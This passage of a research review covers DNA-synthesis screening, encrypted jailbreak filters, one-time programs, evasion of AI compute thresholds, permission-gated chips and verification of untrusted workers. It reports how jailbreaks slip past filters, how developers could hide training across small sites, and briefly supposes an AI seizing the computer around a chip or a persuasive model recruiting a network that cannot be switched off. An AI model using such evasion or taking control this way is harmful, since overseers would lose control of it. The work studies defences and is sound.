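Some laboratories have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, such as developing vaccines. A laboratory's biosafety officer can sign a digital permit listing what it may buy, and the customer confirms each order with a physical security key or a one-time code. The system then lets the order through and notifies the officer. Permits identify who is entitled to the result, which is information the screener lacked in the key search.

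### Flaws around the cryptography

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined the software instead of the mathematics. They worked out some of its procedures from the source code because the written descriptions were incomplete. They then used a program that searches for every essentially different way a message exchange can unfold, including those that involve an attacker.

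Sherman and colleagues found that a DNA company could be sure it had reached a real server, but the server couldn't reliably tell which company it was talking to. A corrupt server could therefore pose as an honest company, use up that company's query allowance, and learn parts of the hazard list. They built a working demonstration.

The software also didn't tie each of the database's answers to the question it answered. If a company had reconnected within the same secure session, an attacker could have swapped one answer for another. The software didn't allow such reconnections, so this was a danger only for future versions.

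Sherman and colleagues rate both risks as low. In the first case, the attacker has to compromise a server or trick companies into using a false one, and SecureDNA's staff would probably notice the extra queries. Customers' orders appeared to stay secret throughout.

Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the first flaw with a change of about five lines, which Sherman and colleagues had proposed and proved correct in their model. It also added an optional mode in which the database signs each answer together with a fingerprint of the question. This mode should fix the second flaw if the programmers implemented it properly, but Sherman and colleagues had not studied it.

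The two teams still disagree about how much the hazard list's secrecy matters. SecureDNA's developers say it isn't very important, in part because most known hazards are already public, and they rely mainly on monitoring to catch people who probe the list. Sherman and colleagues answer that a much simpler system would do if the list didn't need to be secret, and that careful monitoring is expensive to keep up for years. Their second point is persuasive because a correct protocol keeps working without monitoring.

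### Providers that do not screen

This cryptography can't make a company take part. A company that skips the check can make any sequence, and a customer with bad intentions needs to find only one such company or get a machine that doesn't screen. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of an industry group voluntarily screen about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, but the people who most need screening are the most likely to look for a supplier outside it.

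Governments have begun to require screening of nucleic acid synthesis. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes the US move from voluntary screening towards law and similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that US rules on market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers.

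Companies that make DNA have also asked for a law requiring screening and recordkeeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter calling for one, signed by leaders of these companies and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want the law, since those that screen carefully bear costs that less careful competitors avoid.

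On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. A government agency will test the screening software, and laboratory machines that print DNA will have to refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years.

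The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, and bills in both chambers could do so.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that by 2030, more than 80% of companies selling DNA or the machines that make it will screen both orders and customers. They also want to keep it hard for outsiders to tell which companies would let a dangerous order through, because up to a fifth of companies might not screen both even if the goal is met.

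### Screening prompts that the provider cannot read

There is no good equivalent of a list of forbidden sequences for conversations with a language model, so if the user's prompt is encrypted, the provider has to run a whole filter under encryption. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and withholds the answer if the prompt fails the filter.

The server runs both the model and the filter on the encrypted prompt. The filter produces an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 if the prompt seems safe and close to 0 if it doesn't. The server can't read g, so it can't simply decide whether to send the answer. It calculates a mixture instead:

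g × (the model's answer) + (1 − g) × (a standard refusal)

The user receives the answer if g is 1 and the refusal if g is 0. The server does the same arithmetic in both cases and never learns which one it sent.

g is only approximately 0 or 1 because encrypted arithmetic of this kind has small errors. If g were 0.01 for a forbidden prompt, 1% of the answer would remain in the mixture, and a user could recover it after decryption. The server therefore adds random noise in proportion to 1 − g, which hides the remainder of a forbidden answer and is close to zero when the answer is allowed.

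Min and colleagues tested three existing filters for protecting a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran each filter on 2,215 jailbreaks of six kinds and 1,805 harmless prompts. Llama Guard is a separate language model that reads the prompt. JBShield examines the protected model's internal state, and GradSafe calculates how training the model to comply with the prompt would change its parameters.

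| | Jailbreaks that succeeded (average of six kinds) | Harmless prompts refused | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 1.83% | about 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 11.0% | 0.06% | about 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 10.8% | 0.17% | about 110 GiB |

The encrypted filters made the same decision as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time, so encryption barely affected their accuracy. But the filters themselves were weak. Although Llama Guard cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 13% to 2%, it barely reduced the success rate of attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation (16.3% without it and 16.2% with it).

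Even with no filter, 89% of the jailbreaks failed on average, presumably in large part because the model itself refused. In this test, the model's own judgment stopped far more jailbreaks than any added filter did. This result fits the view of Ball and colleagues, though it comes from one model and a set of known attacks.

The filters added no delay, because each finished before the model had written its reply of up to 200 tokens, but they needed a second high-end chip. Llama Guard can also share the main model's encrypted data, which needs no extra memory but halves the number of requests the server can handle at once, from sixteen to eight.

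A user whose prompt fails can try again without the provider knowing that anything failed. If each attempt had an independent 7.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 77%, compared with 90% without the filter. Real attempts are not independent, but a filter that an attacker can test repeatedly in secret gives much less protection than its score on single prompts suggests. A provider could limit the number of requests from each account. It could also change the design to learn how many prompts failed, but not which ones, and this would reduce users' privacy only slightly.

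### Programs that run only a set number of times

An overseer can easily limit the number of attempts while the program stays on its own machines. For example, SecureDNA's key holders can refuse to process more pieces than a company plausibly needs. The limit is much harder to enforce once someone else has a copy of the program, because they can run it as often as they like or, if it has a built-in counter, restore an earlier copy whenever the counter runs out.

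In 2008 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed one-time programs, which a user can run on a single input of their choice. The user learns the result for that input and nothing else about the program. A k-time program works for k inputs. Software alone can't enforce these limits, because a user could copy the program and run the copy on another input, so the design adds a simple hardware device called a one-time memory. It stores two values, lets the user read either one, and then makes the other permanently unreadable.

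A program that computes a AND b for two bits shows how this works. The maker chooses two random passwords for a, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1, and puts them in a one-time memory. The maker does the same for b with a second memory. The program is a table of four encrypted entries, one for each combination of a and b. Each entry contains the result for its combination, and decrypting it requires both matching passwords.

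Someone who wants the result for a = 1 and b = 0 reads the corresponding password from each memory. These two passwords open one entry, which contains 0. The other three entries stay locked, because each needs at least one password that is now gone.

In a longer program, most entries contain a password for the next table instead of a final result. This is Andrew Yao's 1980s method for two-party computation, except that the memories replace the second party. A 40-bit input needs 40 memories. The simplest k-time program is a bundle of k one-time programs, each with its own tables and memories.

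The security of these programs depends partly on ordinary encryption and partly on the hardware. The memory must never reveal the value that the user didn't choose, even to someone who takes it apart. This is a weaker requirement than calculating in secret, because the memory does no calculations with its values and an unread value gives off no signals. But it is still a physical assumption, and people with good laboratory equipment have extracted secrets from many chips that were supposed to be tamper-proof.

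Researchers have looked for ways to replace the hardware. Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila showed in 2013 that quantum states alone cannot do this for ordinary programs, even though nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. If a program always gives the same result for the same input, a user can read that result without disturbing the state, reverse the calculation and start again with a different input. Rishab Goyal and Vipul Goyal proposed in 2017 that a blockchain could count the runs, since no single user can rewind it. Their method requires honest participants to hold most of the blockchain's stake, and it relies on a powerful form of encryption that is still far from practical.

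Limiting how many times a program can run works best against harm that requires many runs. Suppose the program that tests passwords for the family archive worked only ten times. An owner who half remembers the password might well succeed, while a thief guessing among 2^40 possibilities would have about one chance in 110 billion. The limit does not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer, so the program would also have to check each question, and that check would face the difficulties described above.

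One-time programs are also bulky, because each run uses up a complete set of tables. A common version needs 32 bytes for every AND operation. Multiplying two small numbers takes about a hundred ANDs, so a language model with 8 billion parameters would need tens of terabytes of tables for each token of output. For now the method suits small programs, such as a password test or a digital signature. The limit on runs applies to each copy separately, so a thief with a thousand copies of the ten-use password test would have 10,000 guesses.

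## Limiting how much computing power can be combined

An overseer may be able to tell how big a job is without knowing what it is for. Very large computations need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and usually a very large building, and encryption hides none of these. A limit on size also doesn't require the overseer to define harm or read anyone's data, but it treats useful and harmful jobs of the same size alike.

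Size limits help only against harm that takes an enormous amount of computation. Breaking into one account takes far less. Even if testing a key took a million operations, trying all 2^40 keys would take about 10^18, a millionth of what the strictest proposal below would permit. The limits therefore concern training AI models, where the number of operations is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

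### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main thresholds, with their status in spring 2026:

| Rule | Operations in training | What applies above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety evaluations, including tests by people trying to make the model misbehave | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Disclosure and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million | Law |
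| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Ended January 2025 |
| Treaty proposed by Aaron Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | A ban | Proposal |

Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet using about 5 × 10^23 operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold.

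A limit on total operations is hard to enforce, because the operations add up over months and only the developer keeps count. Scher and colleagues would therefore also make owners register any cluster faster than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, and real training usually reaches less than half that speed. Several unregistered clusters working together could still break the ban, though one alone barely could. The US export rules of 2000 had the same gap, because they covered only single machines.

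### Training one model at many small sites

Rahman and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the study tests how well Scher's proposal would hold up. It considers a well-funded developer who wants to train a model above a threshold without reporting it. The developer spreads the chips over many sites, each just small enough to escape registration. The sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and train with DiLoCo, in which copies of a model learn separately and only occasionally exchange their changes. The authorities search for the sites using satellite and thermal images, power and water records, internet monitoring and inspections.

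The developer has up to 740 days. A longer run would make little sense, because someone who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake it. At today's rate of progress, the limit would be only about four and a half months, but Rahman assumes that a treaty has slowed progress sharply.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much of the sites' work would be useful:

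equivalent computation = operations performed × η

The equivalent computation is what a single data centre would need to train the same model equally well. The efficiency η is a number between 0 and 1, and is itself a product:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- **η_H** covers the loss from letting the copies train alone for H steps between exchanges. It equals 1 − α log₁₀(H), where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. With 50 steps, the loss is about 8.5%.
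- **η_comp** covers the loss from compressing what the sites send. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on the results of Covenant-72B.
- **η_rep** covers the loss from averaging many copies that have learned from different text. Two copies may have found different good solutions, and the average of the two can be worse than either. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually causes the largest loss.
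- **η_act** applies only when a model is too big for one site, so that several sites each hold a part and pass compressed results to one another. Otherwise it is 1.

With 34 sites of 16 chips each, for example, η is about 0.37, so the sites would have to perform roughly 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match 10^25 operations in a single data centre.

### Why the larger runs achieve less than they seem to

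Even the equivalent computation overstates how good the model would be. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a model that is too small for the amount of computation. For any amount of computation, there is a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Training a small model on far more text than this still improves it, but slowly.

Rahman therefore multiplies by another factor, χ, to get the quality-adjusted computation. This is the computation a data centre would need to produce an equally good model if it chose the best model size.

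| Equivalent computation | Sites | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(The two-site run slightly overshoots its target, because one site would not be enough.)

Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations multiplies the cost by more than 120 but only about triples the quality-adjusted computation. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 well-used operations. That is about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and a third of its estimate for GPT-5. Training methods have improved since 2023, so the model would probably be better than GPT-4. But the leading companies also have better methods, along with far more computing power. Rahman's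 conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" therefore seems too strong.

Rahman argues that the adjustment is too harsh on models that are only somewhat too small, because developers often choose a smaller model that costs them less when people use it. That is a fair point about the cheaper runs, but the model in the most expensive run would be trained on 51 times the ideal amount of text.

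The model may need more text than exists. It has 180 billion parameters, and a common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter is ideal, so it would need about 180 trillion tokens. Rahman acknowledges that the largest runs need more text than anyone has assembled from the open web, but puts the amount at only tens of trillions. A developer could reuse text, but the benefit would shrink each time.

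The costs of $31 million and $3.8 billion also apply only if Scher's limit on clusters is in force. They don't apply to evading today's EU and California laws alone. Neither law makes owners register clusters, so a developer prepared to break it could use fewer, larger sites and lose less efficiency.

### How far to trust the simulation

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters. The largest simulated runs use up to 250 times as many copies. With more pessimistic assumptions about models divided between sites, the quality-adjusted computation at 2,000 sites falls by about half.

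Covenant-72B's results came out after Rahman first built the simulator, so they provide a useful check on it. The simulator's assumption of 16-fold compression was too cautious, since the real run achieved 146-fold compression with little loss. But Covenant-72B used about 200 times less computation than the largest simulated run.

Rahman considers the exact figures above 10^26 operations very uncertain, but is confident that distributed training can cross the thresholds. That claim is most convincing for the cheapest run, which needs only two sites and a model of 91 billion parameters, not much larger than Covenant-72B.

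The simulator also assumes that every site finishes its work on time. Rahman expects failures to matter little, since known methods let a run continue without the missing sites, but someone still has to repair the failed hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, the largest simulated run, with 75,000 chips, would have about 36 failures a day across 4,706 secret locations.

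### Finding the small sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden on everyone else:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
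| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Slower connections would make evasion much more expensive. At 10 megabits per second, reaching 10^25 operations would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But the average American home can upload at 57 megabits per second, so a 10-megabit limit would have to slow down whole countries. Monitoring traffic does little to detect evasion because almost all traffic is encrypted and each site would send less than many households could.

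**Registration by memory** would cover some older chips that are slow but have a lot of memory, which Scher's proposal misses because it counts only speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips together are about as fast as 16 H100s, so they would not have to be registered under that proposal, but they have more than three times the memory and can hold a much larger model. Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would reduce the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more.

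More sites also mean more people who know about them. Rahman suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would do the same for violations of chip export rules. Such a program could start at once, without new hardware, but it would rarely reach people who work for a foreign government.

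A chip registry would record who owns each chip, and a location check could test whether the chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying the answer could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

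Location checks alone would not find a particular building. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the research centre CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. But an overseer could notice if many chips stopped reporting, and investigators could then trace purchases and inspect suspected sites. Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once, because modern training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

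### Chips that wait for permission

A location check shows where a chip is, but doesn't limit what it does. In *Crypto-fed Computation*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, proposes chips that work only while they receive a steady supply of cryptographic permissions. In the version based on signed messages, a chip and a separate controller each hold a secret signing key that nobody can read out. They exchange public keys when someone sets up the system, so that each can recognise the other's signature. After that:

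1. The chip sends a signed request to perform a certain number of operations.
2. The controller checks the signature and decides whether to agree.
3. If it agrees, it sends back a signed permission for that number.
4. The chip checks the permission and counts its operations against it.
5. When the count runs out, the chip stops or slows to a crawl unless it has received another permission.

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a permission for 3.6 × 10^18 operations would last an hour at that rate. The overseer could stop the chip by withholding the next permission, without having to find the chip or send it a command. This would work even if an AI had taken over the computer around the chip.

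The one-time programs in the previous section limit how often someone can run one program. Aguirre's chips would limit everything someone runs, but they rely even more on hardware, since anyone who could alter the counter would get unlimited computation. Aguirre wants altering the counter to be about as hard as remanufacturing the chip.

He also describes a simpler version in which the maker builds a list of locks into each chip. The controller releases secret numbers, each of which opens one lock and allows a fixed amount of work. The chip then erases that lock. This version needs less software, but a chip would become useless once it ran out of locks.

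In principle, counting operations at the chip stops developers from avoiding a limit by spreading their chips across small sites, because the total is the same wherever the chips are. But the controller has to know which chips the same developer is using. If every owner could have 10^22 operations without explanation, a developer with a thousand front companies could have 10^25. This is the same problem as linking accounts in stateful monitoring. A developer might also save up permissions and use them all at once. Aguirre thinks this would be easy to prevent, and one way would be to give each permission an expiry time.

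Aguirre sees the chips mainly as an independent check on large, known clusters, because anyone who objects to the control could buy other chips. Buyers would also have little reason to prefer a more complicated chip that someone else can switch off. He suggests that governments could subsidise such chips or require them as a condition for exports.

### Hardware controls in late 2026

The controls that are now close to adoption deal with where chips are, not how much they compute. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to countries such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year to require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted, such as location signals or "periodic"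 inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected. This is a good objection, and Rahman recommends short notice for the same reason.

The industry has given conflicting answers about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100 chips.

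Nvidia has since moved towards tracking on its own. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described Nvidia's location check as an optional update that had not yet been released. Dylan Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia has given no start date.

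On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One bill would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The measures were not yet law on 4 December.

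None of this would make a chip count its operations or wait for permission. The closest proposal to Aguirre's idea is a bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be checked before the chip could connect. Rahman notes that many chips already in use can't be upgraded with such controls, so they would be a problem for years even if the bill passed.

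### Who should hold the keys

Whoever holds the controller's key can see how much computation each owner uses and can stop it. Aguirre leaves open whether the keyholder should be a company's own security team, the chip's manufacturer or a government agency. A security team could stop an AI system that its colleagues had lost control of, but it would be a weak check on the company's management. A government would be more independent of the company, but could use the key against a political opponent or a foreign competitor.

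Foreign buyers already worry about this. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over allegations that it could track and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). If the chips a country depends on can be disabled from abroad, it has a strong reason to make its own.

Aguirre suggests that one body could grant permissions while another watches. Each chip would spend digital tokens on a public ledger, so anyone could add up the computation without being able to stop it. This would help outsiders notice favouritism or abuse, but it would also publish how much each owner computes.

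Another possibility is to split the key, using the same mathematics as secret sharing, so that several holders have to sign each permission. Suppose there are five holders and any three can sign. A thief or a corrupt official with one share could not authorise a secret run or shut down a rival. Permissions would stop only if three holders refused or failed. If each holder were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least three would be unavailable for about one in 100,000 requests. If all five had to sign, almost 5% of requests would fail.

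Requiring more signatures makes a dangerous run harder to authorise, but it lets fewer holders stop everyone else. If the American and Chinese governments both had to sign, either could switch off every chip in the other country by refusing. If any three of five governments had to sign, no single government could switch off the others' chips, but three allied governments could. The holders would have to agree beforehand on when they may refuse, and people whose work they stopped would need somewhere to appeal.

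### Networks with no off switch

The evader discussed so far is a single developer who controls all the sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training of this kind "distributed". They reserve "decentralised" for training in which a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. No project had fully achieved decentralised training when they wrote, but several start-ups were aiming for it.

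Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training would weaken control. More people could train powerful models, and a developer could more easily split a run between cloud providers to stay below a threshold. The most serious problem is that there might be nobody whom authorities could order to stop. An ordinary model whose parameters are public can still be hard to run on a large scale without a data centre, which authorities can shut down, but a peer-to-peer network can reorganise itself and carry on when some of its computers disappear.

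Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls on hardware still matter, because low-communication methods change where people can compute but not how much computation they need. They also think decentralised training could keep a few companies from gaining too much power and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They take no position on whether it is good on balance.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that decentralized training would reduce risk overall. Long works at Pluralis, which trains models on consumer graphics cards, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In Protocol Learning, people who contribute computing power receive part-ownership of the model. Each computer holds only a piece of the model, and nobody can assemble a working copy for less than it would cost to train a new one. Anyone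 who wanted to remove the model's safeguards would need other owners to agree. Everyone could also see how the model was trained, and smaller countries could own a share of a leading model instead of depending on a foreign company.

This case depends on keeping the model in pieces, and Long's paper doesn't explain how to do that. Shared ownership also protects outsiders only if the owners care about them. Votes based on computing power would favour the largest contributors, who might profit from a harmful use. Long also goes too far in claiming that openness would entirely remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour, because people can know every text a model learned from and still not know what it will do.

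Long identifies the "No-Off Problem" as the greatest long-term risk of his proposal. The model would keep running unless nearly all the participants took their computers out of the network within a short time, and they might be reluctant to leave if it was earning them money. A persuasive model could also recruit new participants.

Long describes one emergency measure, in which outsiders join a dangerous training run and spend heavily to spoil it with bad contributions. This would work only if the network's checks on its workers were imperfect. Better checks would protect honest training runs, but they would also prevent outsiders from stopping dangerous ones this way. Long thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only option.

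Chips that stop by default would solve the No-Off Problem, because the network's computers would stop when their permissions ran out, wherever they were. But a network like Pluralis's runs on consumer graphics cards, so the permissions would have to cover cards in people's homes as well as chips in data centres.

### What the limits cost honest users

The EU and California thresholds now in force apply only to developers of very large AI models, who have to test them or disclose information about them. A lower threshold would affect more people. For example, the ban that Scher and colleagues propose would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, whatever its developers meant to do with it. The ban would have allowed Covenant-72B under monitoring, though it is unclear how anyone would monitor a training run that strangers could join without approval.

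Registration is a small burden now, but a fixed limit will apply to more people as chips improve. Rahman expects ordinary servers with eight chips to stay well below the memory limit, and eight H100s do, with 640 gigabytes in total. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems have 192 gigabytes per chip and more than twice the speed, so eight chips of that generation exceed both the memory and speed limits. Everyone who contributed to Covenant-72B needed at least eight chips of that generation and would have had to register. An overseer could raise the limits over time, but that would also allow larger secret sites.

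Chip-level permissions would affect the most people, because counting operations doesn't distinguish training an AI model from folding proteins. At its peak rate in 2020, Folding@home would have performed 10^24 operations in less than five days, so a strict limit at that level on all computation would have stopped its coronavirus research within a week. The overseer could exempt such projects, but would then have to check that the chips were folding proteins, and a size limit was supposed to avoid the need to know a job's purpose.

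## Checking the work of strangers and paying them to be honest

A requester who relies on strangers' machines has to find out whether the strangers did the work. In the key search, a report of "nothing found" looks the same whether or not the worker searched. The requester can catch idle workers by checking some of their work, and can use pay and deposits to make honest work more profitable than idling.

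### Repeating tasks and planting answers

The simplest check is SETI@home's method of giving every task to two workers and comparing their answers. It fails if both return the same wrong answer, which can happen without collusion. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) point out in *State of the Art Report* that repetition relies on failures being unrelated, but cloud services often run the same hardware and software, so a single fault can corrupt both results.

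In 2001 Philippe Golle and Mironov proposed a much cheaper check, which hides tasks with known answers among the real ones. If the requester knows a piece of the original text, it works like this:

1. The requester picks ten random keys from a worker's range and encrypts the known text with each of them.
2. The requester mixes the ten results with the real target and sends the worker the whole list.
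3. The worker tests every key in the range and returns any key that produces something on the list.
4. The requester pays only if all ten planted keys come back.

A worker who tests half the range has a (1/2)^10 chance, or about one in 1,000, of finding all ten planted keys. Planting ten keys for each of the 1,000 workers takes 10,000 encryptions, which one machine can do in a hundredth of a second.

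The check is weaker against workers who skip only a small part of the range. Someone who tests 90% of it finds all ten planted keys 35% of the time. A worker who knows that there are exactly ten can also stop after finding the tenth, which saves about 9% of the work on average with no risk of being caught. The requester can prevent this by varying the number of planted keys and adding false targets that match nothing in the range.

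Planted answers also have to look like real ones, and Szajda and colleagues show that this can be hard. If the requester doesn't know any of the original text, workers searching for a decryption key can only look for keys that produce plausible text. To plant an answer, the requester must first find a wrong key that happens to produce such text, which may take more computation than giving every task to two workers.

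For problems that ask for the best solution, such as the shortest route through 50 cities, Szajda and colleagues suggest letting the workers produce the planted answers. The requester first gives a small share of the tasks to two workers each, then uses the best results to check everyone else. If this first wave covers 2% of the tasks, it will almost certainly contain at least 100 of the best 10,000 routes. To keep the planted routes hidden, the requester has to ask for something like "any route shorter than 110" rather than for routes of certain exact lengths. The method also causes delay, because most workers can't start until the first wave has finished.

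### Settling a dispute by checking one step

Planted answers suit searches, where a task consists of many separate trials. For a long calculation in which each step depends on the last, a requester can use refereed delegation. Several workers do the same job, and if they disagree, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong.

Suppose two workers solve the small time-lock puzzle described earlier, which squares 2 ten times and each time keeps the remainder after division by 253. One reports 71 and the other 174. The referee doesn't repeat the calculation, but asks both for some of their intermediate numbers:

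| After | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 squarings | 81 | 81 |
| 8 squarings | 31 | 104 |
| 6 squarings | 236 | 236 |
| 7 squarings | 36 | 37 |

The workers' results first differ at the seventh squaring. The referee squares 236, divides by 253 and gets a remainder of 36, so worker 2 is wrong. Each question roughly halves the number of squarings in dispute, so the day-long puzzle, with 86.4 billion squarings, would need at most 37 questions and one squaring by the referee.

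A dishonest worker might invent intermediate numbers to suit the referee's questions. To prevent this, each worker first sends the referee a hash of its complete record. The hash is a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different record that matches it. The workers compute it using a tree of hashes, each made from the two below it, so they can prove that a single number belongs to the record by revealing a few dozen hashes.

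The fingerprint also helps check reports of "nothing found". Two idle workers can easily make the same report, but they are very unlikely to send the same fingerprint unless they conspire.

The referee accepts the correct answer if at least one worker is honest, and it doesn't have to know which one. If all the workers lie, the referee may accept a wrong answer.

### Checking AI models

*Verde*, by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), adapts refereed delegation to AI. When two workers disagree about the result of a training run, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the first operation in that step where their results differ, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

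Saving the whole model after every step would take too much time and storage. The workers might instead save it only 20 times during the run. After a dispute, they would rerun only the disputed twentieth, saving 20 more copies, and so on. In total, they would repeat less than 6% of the training.

Verde requires honest workers to get exactly the same numbers, and on AI chips they often don't, because rounding depends on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, so a referee could mistake an honest worker for a cheat.

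Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. On Nvidia A100 chips, a model with 8 billion parameters took about twice as long to run with RepOps, so two workers running it used about four times as much chip time as one ordinary run. A model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer to run, but training a much smaller model took about four times as long. The published version also required each worker to use a single chip, so it would not have worked for Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, whose contributors each needed at least eight.

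*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and allows for small rounding differences. As a model writes, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, because rounding affects large numbers least. The worker stores them as the formula of a curve through 128 points, much as Shamir's method stores a secret. The formula takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size of the full lists.

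To check the work, someone else runs the finished text through the same model, finds the largest numbers again and accepts small differences from the original ones. Checking is much faster than writing because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Jaghouar and colleagues found it up to 100 times faster in the INTELLECT-2 run.

In tests on three models, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the worker and the checker used different chips. That is a very good result for a check that takes so little compute. But the checker needs a copy of the model, and a worker could make any change small enough to look like rounding without being caught.

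### Proofs that need no second worker

A requester can use a cryptographic proof to verify that one worker did a job correctly, without anyone repeating it. The requester asks a few random questions instead of doing a long check.

Suppose a worker multiplies two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, A and B, and returns the product C. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the requester can pick a list x of 1,000 random numbers and test whether

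A(Bx) = Cx

which takes only three million. If the numbers wrap around at a prime near two billion, as they do in some proof systems, a wrong C passes this test at most about once in two billion tries.

A full proof applies related tests to every step of a program. The worker commits to all the intermediate numbers by hashing them before it learns the random questions, so it can't adjust the numbers to fit. The requester doesn't need to see most of the numbers.

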